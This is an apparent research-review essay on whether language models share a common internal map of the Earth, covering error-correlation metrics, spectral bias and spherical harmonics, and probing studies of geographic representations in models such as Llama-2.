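Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability, over all questions, that the two models give the same answer when each draws from its own answer probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as expected, and 1 is the maximum. For two land-or-water maps that are each 85 per cent correct, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.745. If they agreed on 90 per cent of points, and we used their definite answers instead of probabilities,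 CAPA would be 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61.

Using the probabilities helps with confident models but can hide agreement between blurred maps. If two identical maps give the correct answer a probability of 0.7 at every point, $c_{\text{obs}}$ and $c_{\text{exp}}$ both equal 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so CAPA is 0. Anyone who applies CAPA to the cruder maps should first label each pixel as either land or water, which the definition allows.

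Like the capacity argument for convergence, both studies fit henry's cruder maps poorly, since the most similar errors came from the better models.

### Two ways to overestimate the similarity

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three pairs of models, and leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed this. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The paper lists overlapping training data, similar later training and similar architecture as possible causes, but doesn't test any of them.

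The correlation itself is less impressive than it looks, because both errors in a pair subtract the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose their probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and pay no attention to the question or to each other. If half the outcomes are yes, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, and their errors will have a correlation of

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.86.$$

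So a correlation of 0.77 doesn't by itself show that the models share any mistakes. The same problem would arise if someone subtracted the true map from each of two blurred land-or-water maps and correlated the remainders.

Spiro also found that all three models leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their pattern of bias across five subject areas resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. This fits the idea that models inherit bias from human writing, although a correlation based on five points is very uncertain.

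A test's format can also make models appear to share gaps in knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time. If models share a gap in knowledge, they should get the questions that need that knowledge right or wrong together, whichever letter the correct answer has. But the largest such pattern, after differences in overall skill, followed the letter of the correct answer. It depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81 per cent of its replies when the options were in their original order.

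When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four orders, little structure remained. The remaining structure was of borderline statistical significance and depended on two pairs of near-identical models, Phi-3 with Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and perhaps on Llama-3.2-1B again. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because Ali recorded only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option the model chose. But a similar problem could affect the land-or-water maps, because a preference for the word "Land" would add land in the same uncertain places for every model that had it. Also asking the yes-or-no question "Is this point at sea?" would help to separate such a preference from geographic knowledge.

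### Uneven records of the world

If models learn their maps from documents, they should be least accurate about the places that documents cover least. Decoupes and colleagues tested ten widely used models and found better knowledge of Western countries than of much of Africa, eastern Europe and the Middle East. They note that Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, favour urban, wealthy and English-speaking places.

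They also looked for distorted distances inside the models. For two cities, they computed

$$\text{GDI} = \frac{1 + D_{\text{sem}}}{1 + D_{\text{geo}}},$$

where $D_{\text{sem}}$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the cities' vectors and $D_{\text{geo}}$ is their distance on the Earth, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A value above 1 means that the model holds the cities further apart than geography would suggest. Cities in Africa, eastern Europe and parts of south-east Asia came out too far from the rest of the world, while those in Oceania came out close to it despite their isolation. Decoupes and colleagues suspect that texts seldom mention neighbouring cities together in the regions that writers neglect. That explanation relies on word statistics, so the distortion doesn't favour particular documents over the general habits of writers.

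Their results for two smaller models are better evidence that the source matters. BERT, which was trained partly on Wikipedia, sometimes beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, a model about 70 times as large, at naming a city's country. GeoLM, a relative of BERT with further training on sentences generated from OpenStreetMap, represented distances much more faithfully than the others, but it had lost nearly all its ability to name a city's country. So training on one particular source can change a model's internal geography, even when the model can no longer use it to answer questions.

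The study closest to henry's method is by Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions*. They split several areas into 20 km squares and asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the centre of each square lay inside a region with no official border, such as the Alps. They scored each pair of models by dividing the area both placed in the region by the area at least one placed in it. The scores were 0.53 to 0.60 for the Alps, 0.23 to 0.64 for Kashmir, and 0.79 to 0.87 for the division between northern and southern California. For the Sahara, where they tested only two models, the score was 0.23.

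Karimi and colleagues attribute the agreement on California to how often people write about it. Comparing California with the Sahara is not quite fair, because every square in California had to be either north or south, which makes agreement easier. Still, models that had all learned from one description of the Sahara should have agreed more than these did. Perhaps these models learned from several descriptions that put the desert's edge in different places.

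Karimi and colleagues also noticed stray squares near 0° N 0° E, in the Gulf of Guinea. Geographers call this point Null Island because databases often place records there when the real coordinates are missing. Karimi and colleagues suggest that models may have inherited this error. If so, the squares would point to a shared source, as an invented street does when it appears on two maps. But the grid was meant to cover only certain African countries, none of which reaches that point, so the squares may have come from the files used to draw the grid. The land-or-water maps offer a cleaner test because the correct answer there is water. That test would need to exclude maps like the one from Qwen with a cross along equal coordinates, since the cross runs through the same point.

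Shared errors of this kind are easier to count outside geography. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write it from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. Their accuracies ranged from 74.5 to 81.5 per cent, so if their errors were independent, we would expect all four to be wrong on only five or six questions. The models also tended to misjudge the same features, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between pairs. Their wrong answers were far more often "yes" than "no".

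Fukui blames the web text that all four developers collect, because the models differ in nearly everything else. That is plausible, but a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce some of the same pattern. The correlations compare only ten features, and the answer key is open to dispute. Nearly 44 per cent of the unanimous errors concern whether a script was "used for religion", a question on which historians could reasonably differ. Without that question, 97 unanimous errors remain, still far more than chance would produce. However, the models agreed only moderately on which scripts they knew well, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.58, so even if they share a corpus, they evidently did not learn the same things from it.

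The land-or-water maps also show both shared and distinct errors. One reader of henry's post thought the whole Indian Ocean was a weak spot for every model except Grok. Another pointed out that Llama 3's map had a thin South America and patches of ocean in Asia, mistakes unlike the enormous Australia on Qwen's map. Learning from the same gazetteer might explain the shared weakness in the Indian Ocean, but not the differences between Llama 3 and Qwen.

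### Removing the common documents

Models could share an internal map because they learned from the same documents. For example, models trained on the same gazetteer might all compress it into similar arrangements of places. But the same documents don't always produce the same map, since Park's models sometimes arranged the same cities differently just because training started from different random numbers. Researchers have to vary the documents to find out what they contribute.

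Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of small models on datasets that shared anything from none to all of their examples, keeping the size of the datasets and the design of the models the same. For text, they cut a collection of children's stories or of Shakespeare into 80 blocks and divided the blocks between two small language models. In nearly all the experiments, CKA rose with the overlap, including on material that neither model had seen in training. So common documents make models more alike internally. But when they gave two image models the same pictures and changed only what the models had to recognise, CKA rose as the tasks became more similar. Common data is therefore one of at least two causes, and the experiments don't measure how much it contributes in models thousands of times larger.

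*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about models with no documents in common. The researchers used sentences and their translations to compare small models that had each learned from a single language. Across 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78, against 0.17 when the sentences were paired at random. Translations tend to have similar lengths, which may explain part of that gap. After fitting a single rotation between two models, the researchers could also find the right translation 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without it, and similar lengths can hardly explain that result.

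They then tested whether one model could use another's activations. While a German model processed a sentence about one country's capital, they replaced its activations for the country with rotated ones from an English model that was processing a different country. In 85 per cent of cases, this raised the probability of the second country's capital. Across five languages, the figure ranged from 66 to 85 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance and 76 to 98 per cent with activations from the same model. These figures count any rise in probability, so they don't show how often the model named the second country's capital.

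These results are evidence against the strongest form of the shared-documents view, which holds that models trained on different pages would have little in common. They do not rule out a weaker form, because different documents can still have a common source. A French encyclopedia article may be a translation of the English one, and a table of coordinates contains the same numbers in any language. Details of the training text also affect what models learn. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that adding a second language to a model's training changes how it represents English concepts, and that the difference remains after fitting a transformation between the models.

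None of these experiments tested coordinates. Researchers could do so by training several models of the same design, some on FineWeb and some on Common Corpus, after removing from one collection every page whose coordinates also appear in the other. If land-or-water maps from different groups shared as many errors as maps from the same group, shared documents could not be the main cause. Researchers could also check whether the models' internal maps match. To trace the influence of documents, they could add pages about an invented island in the South Atlantic to one collection and see which models draw it. The number of pages needed would also indicate whether real mistakes in gazetteers are common enough to appear on a model's map.

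## The view that any coarse learner draws the same map

Any method that captures only the Earth's large features should produce roughly the same map. On the coarse-learner view, this is enough to explain why the cruder land-or-water maps look alike.

A map made without any text shows how this can happen. *Earth as an Exoplanet* (2019) treats the Earth the way astronomers would see a distant planet, as a single dot whose light changes as it turns. A linear regression converted those changes into a map that showed all the major continents, with some mistakes over the oceans. If that map resembles one from Qwen, the obvious reason is that both resemble the Earth.

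### Slow variation comes first

Neural networks tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a pattern before the rapidly varying parts, which is known as spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles each. The network learned the slowest wave first and the fastest last. The order stayed the same when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest, even though learning the fast waves first would have reduced the error much more.

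Part of the reason is that fast waves are steep. The size of a network's weights limits how steeply its output can change, and the weights grow only gradually during training. Fast waves are also fragile. When Rahaman and colleagues made small random changes to the trained network's weights, the fast waves degraded much more than the slow ones. Something similar might explain why the programming version of Qwen 2.5 lost so much of its map, although further training doesn't change weights at random.

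On a land-or-water map, the answer stays the same across the interior of a continent and changes abruptly at the coast. A network that has learned only slow waves can't reproduce that abrupt change, so it produces a broad hill of probability over the continent, with no peninsulas or islands. This hill looks like the smooth ellipses from which henry inferred an internal notion of distance.

More training doesn't always fix this. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that errors in the fast waves often remain after the overall error has almost stopped falling. More accurate coastlines would also do little to improve a language model's predictions, because very little text depends on whether a given pair of coordinates is at sea.

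The evidence from transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, is less direct. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on ordinary text and tracked which relations between tokens the models learned. The models stopped improving on relations among a few tokens while they were still learning relations among many. By analogy, a model should learn that land is more common in the north before it learns what lies at a particular latitude and longitude. GPT-4o's picture of the Mandelbrot set may show that earlier stage, since its vertical bars mean the answer depended mostly on the first of the two numbers.

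Transformers also tend to learn functions whose output rarely changes when one part of the input changes. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found this bias stronger in transformers than in LSTMs, an older kind of network for text. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traces such biases to the network's components, noting that even transformers with random weights tend to produce simple sequences. Models from different companies could therefore have the same bias just because they are all transformers.

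But a pattern that is simple in text may not be smooth on the globe. Rahaman and colleagues gave their network each input as a position on a line, whereas a language model starts from token embeddings, and nothing forces the embeddings for "2" and "3" to be similar. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) suggests that embeddings may let a transformer start with an arbitrarily complex step, so that its bias towards simple functions applies only to later steps. According to *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026), networks first learn the patterns that dominate their inputs, and an input format that emphasises a faster wave can make them learn it before the slower ones. So we should expect blurred continents only if the model represents numbers roughly in order.

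*Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn common patterns first, and that slow variation is common in nature. This is compatible with the coarse-learner view, since most points on Earth have the same answer as the points around them.

### The Earth in 25 numbers

To test this view, we need a standard way to remove detail from a map. Spherical harmonics provide one. They are the sphere's equivalent of sine waves, and each has a degree that indicates how rapidly it varies. The single harmonic of degree 0 is the same everywhere. Each of the three harmonics of degree 1 is positive on one half of the globe and negative on the other, and one of the five of degree 2 contrasts the poles with the equator. In general, there are $2l+1$ harmonics of degree $l$. A weighted sum of them can approximate any map:

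$$f(\lambda,\phi) \approx \sum_{l=0}^{L}\ \sum_{m=-l}^{l} w_{lm}\,Y_{lm}(\lambda,\phi).$$

Here $\lambda$ is longitude, $\phi$ is latitude, $Y_{lm}$ is a harmonic and $w_{lm}$ is its weight. If $f$ is 1 on land and 0 on water, the sum up to degree $L$ is a smoothed land map. It has $1+3+5+\dots+(2L+1) = (L+1)^2$ weights.

*Localized, High-resolution Geographic Representations with Slepian Functions* (Rao, Crasto and colleagues, 2026) gives the resolution of a map of degree $L$ as about 20,000/$L$ km. A map of degree 4, which has 25 weights, therefore resolves features of about 5,000 km, or 45 degrees. Matching the 2-degree pixels of henry's maps would take degree 90 and 8,281 weights. Spectral bias applies to these harmonics too. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) cites a proof that networks whose inputs are points on spheres learn the lower-degree harmonics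 first.

Geophysicists computed such expansions long before language models existed. *Note on the Representation of the Earth's Surface* (Love, 1908) uses only the first three degrees. The result makes northern Africa the highest land on Earth, but it follows the outline of the continental blocks fairly well. *Spherical harmonic expansion of the continents and oceans distribution function* (Koppelt and Biegel, 1989) gives weights for land and water up to degree 9. *Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (Rußwurm, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) shows that nine weights are enough for a rough outline of the landmasses.

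Whether two landmasses merge depends on the width of the sea between them. On the equator, the middle of South America (about 65° W) and the middle of Africa (about 26° E) are 91 degrees apart. A wave with four cycles around the equator has a crest every 90 degrees, so it can put a crest on each continent and a trough in the Atlantic. A wave with two cycles cannot, because its crests are 180 degrees apart. The South Atlantic should therefore appear as a gap at about degree 4. At that degree, the Mediterranean is far too narrow to separate Africa from Eurasia, Greenland merges with North America, and no clear gap separates Australia from south-east Asia.

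*Spatiospectral concentration on a sphere* gives a more general rule. A map of degree $L$ has roughly $(L+1)^2$ times a region's share of the Earth's surface in independent numbers to describe that region. Using approximate areas gives:

| Landmass | Share of Earth's surface | Numbers at degree 4 | Numbers at degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia | 10.8% | 2.7 | 13 |
| Africa | 6.0% | 1.5 | 7.2 |
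| North America | 4.8% | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| South America | 3.5% | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Australia | 1.5% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Madagascar | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.1 |

If a region's share of the numbers is much less than one, a map can't show it as its own patch of land without much of that land spilling into the surroundings. So even at degree 10, Madagascar merges with Africa, as it does on many of the models' maps.

The Qwen 2.5 maps improve in about the order these expansions suggest. The Earth's degree-1 map is highest in eastern Europe and lowest in the South Pacific, according to a rough calculation from the areas and centres of the continents. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's map looks similar, and the continents separate from one another only in the larger models.

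The smallest model doesn't fit this view. Water covers about 71 per cent of the Earth, so a model that had learned only the average should answer "Water" everywhere, but this one answered "Land". Its map reflects a bias toward a word more than anything it learned about the Earth.

Unlike the convergence view and the studies of correlated errors, the coarse-learner view also explains why the cruder maps should be the most alike. Two maps of degree 1 can differ in only 4 numbers, while two of degree 10 can differ in 121.

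### What the prompt adds

All the models also read the same kind of prompt, which could give their maps common features that have nothing to do with geography.

The letters for the hemispheres are the simplest example. The north-eastern quarter of the globe has the most land and the south-western quarter the least, so a model that used only "N" or "S" and "E" or "W" could also have produced the 1.5-billion-parameter map. One way to check would be to examine the map near the equator and the Greenwich meridian, where the letters would produce sudden changes and the degree-1 harmonics a gradual slope. Another would be to give positions as degrees from the North Pole and degrees east from 0 to 360, so that no letter or minus sign marks the hemisphere.

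The way models split numbers into tokens may also matter. Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models give each digit its own token, while Llama 3 and GPT-4 put up to three digits in one token. The three families that made henry suspect a shared map therefore receive coordinates in the same form. A crude model that relied mainly on the first digit would confuse 15° with 150°, and other models that split numbers this way could make the same mistake.

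One of the Qwen maps has a cross of thin diagonal lines where latitude and longitude are the same number. Spectral bias on a sphere would suppress such lines because they are rapid variation across the surface. But a repeated number is a very simple pattern in the text of the prompt, and that model's answers evidently follow simple patterns in the prompt even when those patterns aren't smooth on the Earth.

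Rußwurm and colleagues trained small networks on 5,000 points labelled as land or ocean and measured how much the input format mattered. With raw latitude and longitude as input, a single linear layer classified 71.4 per cent of new points correctly, about the same as always answering "ocean". A deeper network with the same input scored 90.3 per cent, and one built from sine waves scored 95.1 per cent. With spherical harmonics as input, even the single linear layer scored 94.4 per cent. In other tasks, formats that treated the Earth as a rectangle produced false patterns near the poles. So networks trained on the same planet do not all learn the same map, and some of the similarity between language models' maps may come from their common input.

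### Removing the smoothed map from the comparison

A partial correlation can show whether two models' maps share anything beyond the blurred Earth. It measures how much two maps still resemble each other after a third map has been used to predict both:

$$r_{AB\cdot S} = \frac{r_{AB}-r_{AS}\,r_{BS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AS}^2)(1-r_{BS}^2)}}.$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the maps from models A and B, and $r_{AS}$ and $r_{BS}$ are their correlations with the third map, $S$.

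The following numbers are invented. Suppose each model's map has a correlation of 0.8 with the true map of land and water. If their errors were independent, the two maps would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. We observe 0.85, so the partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.85-0.64}{1-0.64} \approx 0.58.$$

This looks like strong evidence of shared errors, and someone might take it as evidence of a shared globe. But both models may simply have lost the same coastlines. Suppose each map has a correlation of 0.92 with a smoothed land map. Smoothing alone then predicts a correlation of 0.92² = 0.8464 between them, and the partial correlation is

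$$\frac{0.85-0.8464}{1-0.8464} \approx 0.02.$$

Almost nothing is left to explain. The numbers are compatible if the smoothed map correlates at about 0.87 with the true one, because 0.92 × 0.87 is about 0.8.

This method avoids the problem in Spiro's forecasting study, where subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts was enough to create a correlation. But trying enough kinds of smoothing could probably make the excess vanish, so researchers should choose the degree of smoothing before comparing the models, based on how well the smoothed map predicts each model's map separately. Pixels near the poles should count for less because they cover less area.

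Chance can also produce stronger correlations than the number of pixels suggests. A map of degree 4 has only 24 numbers, apart from its average, so two unrelated maps often have a correlation of around 0.2, positive or negative. If all 16,200 pixels were independent, the typical chance correlation would be less than 0.01. To test for chance matches, a researcher could remove the smoothed map from both models' maps, rotate one of the remainders to many random positions on the globe, and count how often it matches the other as well as it did originally.

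Nobody seems to have published this test for language models, though it would be easy to run. A teaching notebook, IAGA's *Spherical Harmonic Models 2* (2019), already computes a smoothed land map from a 5-degree grid of ones and zeros, using degree 5 by default. Its students also learn that the smoothed values can go above 1 or below 0, which a model's probabilities can't, so a more gradual kind of smoothing would be worth trying too.

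Researchers could apply the test to the maps from Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, especially to the weakness they appear to share in the Indian Ocean. Land surrounds the northern part of that ocean on three sides, so smoothing should make it look more like land than the middle of the Pacific does, but shouldn't have that effect in the far south. Researchers could test the temperature estimates that Kuznetsov and colleagues collected in the same way, using a smoothed temperature map instead of the smoothed land map.

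### Errors that smoothing would not produce

Smoothing doesn't explain every error. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model drew an enormous Australia, but smoothing normally shrinks a small continent. Less than half of the area around a point on a rounded coast is land, so the smoothed value there is below 0.5 and the model should answer "Water". Only one model is known to have drawn an oversized Australia, so this error isn't evidence of a shared globe either.

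Shared errors of this kind would be a bigger problem for the view. Kuznetsov and colleagues' maps show that Mistral and Gemma both overestimate temperatures across much of the northern middle latitudes. Smoothing can explain overestimates in the mountains, because it mixes mountain temperatures with those of nearby lowlands. But it also makes the lowlands too cold, so the errors should roughly cancel over a large region. A warm error this widespread needs another cause, such as the training text or the way these models handle the question.

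The view also doesn't explain where the models got their information. Rußwurm and colleagues gave their networks thousands of labelled points, but language models had to learn from text which coordinates are on land. The coarse-learner view is therefore incomplete without one of the text-based explanations. It mainly adds a reason why different texts could lead to similar blobs.

Even if smoothing fully explained the resemblance, the models could still have internal maps. In *there is a globe in your llm*, jacob_drori looked for one by using linear probes to predict a landmark's x, y and z coordinates on a globe. Apart from a constant factor, these coordinates are the three harmonics of degree 1, which are very smooth, so an exact internal globe could consist entirely of very smooth functions. A model with such a globe could still draw blobs if its later layers used it crudely.

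## Whether a single model has one map and uses it

Two models can share an internal map only if each has one. Most of the evidence that models have such maps comes from linear probes, and much of the later work builds on a 2023 study of Llama-2.

### What probes find

Gurnee and Tegmark took 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Each place had an article with at least 5,000 views in three years. The researchers ran every name through Llama-2, saved the activation at the name's last token, and tested the probes on places not used to fit them. For the whole world, $R^2$ was 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored 0.86 within the United States but only 0.36 within New York City. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

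A probe could score well even if the model held several unrelated arrangements, such as one set of latitudes for cities and another for lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one kind of place out when fitting a probe, then tested the probe on that kind. For each place tested, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. This error would be 0.5 for random guessing. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 0.11 to 0.15 when the kind being tested was left out, so one arrangement seems to cover most kinds of place.

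Gurnee and Tegmark also trained the probe with one country left out at a time, to test whether the model had only a tag for each country. If it did, the probe could learn where each tag belongs only from examples, so it should place a left-out country no better than chance. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, which is still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence for a learned map, because tags for regions larger than a country could produce the same result.

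Single neurons provide another kind of evidence. A neuron is one unit inside a layer, with its own weights for reading the activation and adding to it. Gurnee and Tegmark found neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's and whose response follows latitude or longitude for every kind of place. Llama-2's training did not use coordinates as targets, so the researchers did not create this sensitivity.

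jacob_drori's probe for three-dimensional coordinates used a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On places left out of the fitting, its average error was 535 miles, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin, measured in a straight line through the Earth. About 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks were removed beforehand because the model could not name their country, so the figure applies only to places the model knows fairly well. It also doesn't show that the model prefers a globe to a flat map. Linear probes can recover both kinds of coordinates from Llama models, and neither kind is a linear function of the other.

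A probe can find two or three map-like directions among the thousands in a model's activation space, even if something other than geography determines the overall arrangement. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) examined the overall arrangement of countries in the activations of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each country, they checked whether ranking the other countries by distance gave the same order in the activations as on the Earth. The average rank correlation was about 0.21, which means that the nearer of two countries on the Earth was also nearer in the activations about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Geography therefore accounted for only a small part of how the countries were arranged in that model.

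### How much comes from knowing the country

Barenholtz's static embeddings, averaged over the words in each name, reach an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, well short of Llama, although one reader of jacob_drori's post expected very simple programs to do about as well. Before its first layer, Llama-2 reaches only 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, but there the probe has only the starting embedding of the name's last token. That token is usually a fragment of a word, such as "shire" or "grad", which may be enough to suggest a region.

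Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec to tell apart places that share a name, such as the two Georgias. Wikipedia2Vec has a separate vector for every Wikipedia article, fitted to predict the words around links to that article. The table covers the 89 per cent of places that have such a vector.

| Source of the numbers | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Order within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
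|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The middle column is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average from both. A probe that could identify only the country would score 0 there. But a predictor that is given the correct country and always answers with the average position of its places has an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any model in the table. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the true country raises its $R^2$ from 0.88 to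 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. A model can therefore have an $R^2$ of 0.9 on this list if it separates places by country fairly well but captures little of their arrangement within each country.

Barenholtz also looked for words whose static vectors resemble those of places in one part of the world. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to the names of American universities, and southern ones to words such as "dengue". Much of Llama-2's map seems to overlap with such associations. Barenholtz removed the part of the model's activations that the static vectors could predict. This part made up at most a third of the activations' variation, but without it the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

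### The missing continent

Barenholtz's hardest test left out a whole continent at a time. Every method then did worse than if it had guessed the average position of the missing places for each one. Llama-2's $R^2$ was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its median error in longitude was about 150 degrees for both the Americas and Oceania.

The longitude result is less damaging than it looks, because even a perfect internal globe could fail this test. Suppose a model stores x, y and z exactly, so that along the equator x is the cosine of longitude and y is the sine. A linear probe fitted to places spread evenly from 0° to 180° E would settle on

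$$\text{predicted longitude} = 90^\circ - 73^\circ \times \cos(\text{true longitude}),$$

which fits those places with an $R^2$ of about 0.99. But at 90° W the cosine is 0, so the probe answers 90° E, the opposite side of the planet. A fairer test would leave out a continent while fitting a probe for x, y and z, as these coordinates have no edge in the Pacific.

Latitude has no such edge, and when one continent is left out, the others usually cover a similar range of latitudes, so failures there are more informative. With Europe left out, Llama-2's median error in latitude for European places was 34 degrees, about the distance from Paris to the southern edge of the Sahara. With Asia left out, the error for Asian places was only 6.5 degrees. This doesn't prove that the model has no worldwide latitude, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit the remaining continents in many ways, and nothing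 ensures that the fit also works for the missing one. But the result undermines the usual argument for an internal map, that probes generalise to new places, because they do so reliably only when the fitting included other places nearby.

A result in the appendix of Barenholtz's paper is the best evidence against its sceptical reading, and Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack a map. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function of the country could predict, then fitted a new probe to the rest. Within countries, its predictions correlated with true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, much better than the ordinary probe's. The activations therefore contain more local geography than the ordinary probe uses, presumably because a probe fitted to the whole world reduces its error most by getting the country right. Also removing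 the remaining overlap with the word vectors lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so a good part of the local geography is not in the word vectors, at least not in linear form.

The language models also have lower median errors than the article vectors. Llama-2's is 758 km, against 2,448 km for the article vectors. Pythia's is half that of the article vectors, even though their $R^2$ is practically the same. $R^2$ squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can offset better accuracy elsewhere. The article vectors also have two advantages in this comparison. They start with the right place identified, while Llama-2 has to work it out from the name, and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list of places.

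Barenholtz also tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and bigger ones may do better on a missing continent. But static embeddings give only a lower bound on what the statistics of text can supply.

Placing the countries correctly would be enough to produce most of a land-or-water map, because at a resolution of 2 degrees, well-placed countries already look like the continents. It is still unclear whether that arrangement exists in the model or only in the probe. The results for the missing countries suggest that at least some of it is in the model, but the results for the missing continents show that this evidence does not yet extend to the whole globe.

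### A network with no training

In *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue that probe results like Gurnee and Tegmark's are unsurprising. They took the coordinates of places in the top ten countries in the FIFA football ranking, added noise of about 5 degrees or less, and mixed in many columns of random numbers. They then fed this data to a small, untrained network with random weights. A linear probe on the network's activations produced a recognisable, if imperfect, map.

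The experiment shows that a probe can find a map in a network that has no understanding of geography, but the map was already in the input, so it is a poor comparison for probes applied to place names. A closer control would run the same names through a copy of Llama-2 with random weights. Any geography the probe found there would come from the spelling of the names.

### Size, compression and later training

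Probes recover positions more accurately from larger models in many families. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, found this for GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo and Llama-2, and for older models such as BERT. Larger models have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit, so they checked whether length alone could explain the improvement. When they lengthened each activation by repeating it, which adds no information, the scores fell slightly.

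The errors also became more unequal across countries as the models grew. Equal proportional improvement would have left the inequality unchanged, so the countries with the smallest errors must generally have improved by a larger proportion. Probes did somewhat better on countries whose names appear more often in the training text, but a place's population made no difference.

In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) compared versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen on the 1,000 largest towns in France. They fitted each probe to 100 towns and tested it on the other 900. Quantisation, which saves memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits, consistently worsened the results. Llama and Qwen models with 70 billion parameters or more did no better at 4 bits per parameter than models with 7 or 14 billion did at 16 bits. A fair comparison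 of two models' internal maps therefore requires the same precision for both.

Training to follow instructions made positions harder to recover in the Llama family. It made little difference for Qwen and Mistral, except in the first version of Mistral 7B. Decoupes and Guille suggest that the training may have diluted Llama's geographic information, or preserved it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

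Decoupes and Guille also found that a town's position was easier to recover when the prompt asked for its coordinates than when it gave only the name, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found almost no difference. The choice of layer could explain this. Decoupes and Guille used the last layer, whose output is used to predict the next word, while Gurnee and Tegmark reported most of their results from a little past the middle of the model. If so, a model computes a town's position whenever the name appears but keeps it through to the last layer only when the prompt asks for it.

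### Why a readable position may be unused

Suppose an activation contains one number for a town's latitude and another for its country, and every later layer uses only the country. A probe will recover the latitude perfectly, but changing that number will not change any answer. GeoLM may be a real example, since its distances are faithful but its answers about countries are poor. A model can also give good answers without a readable map. For example, gpt-oss-120b gives accurate positions for stars, although its activations show no clear map of the sky.

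The simplest way to test whether a model uses the positions it represents is to switch off part of the model and see which predictions get worse. Gurnee and Tegmark set single neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero and listed the Wikipedia passages where its predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, nearly all of the ten worst cases were about climate. In the worst, the model had to predict the code for a tropical savanna climate, and the probability of the right token fell to about an eighth of its former value. For another neuron, many of the worst cases concerned Europe, such as a sentence calling Etna one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes.

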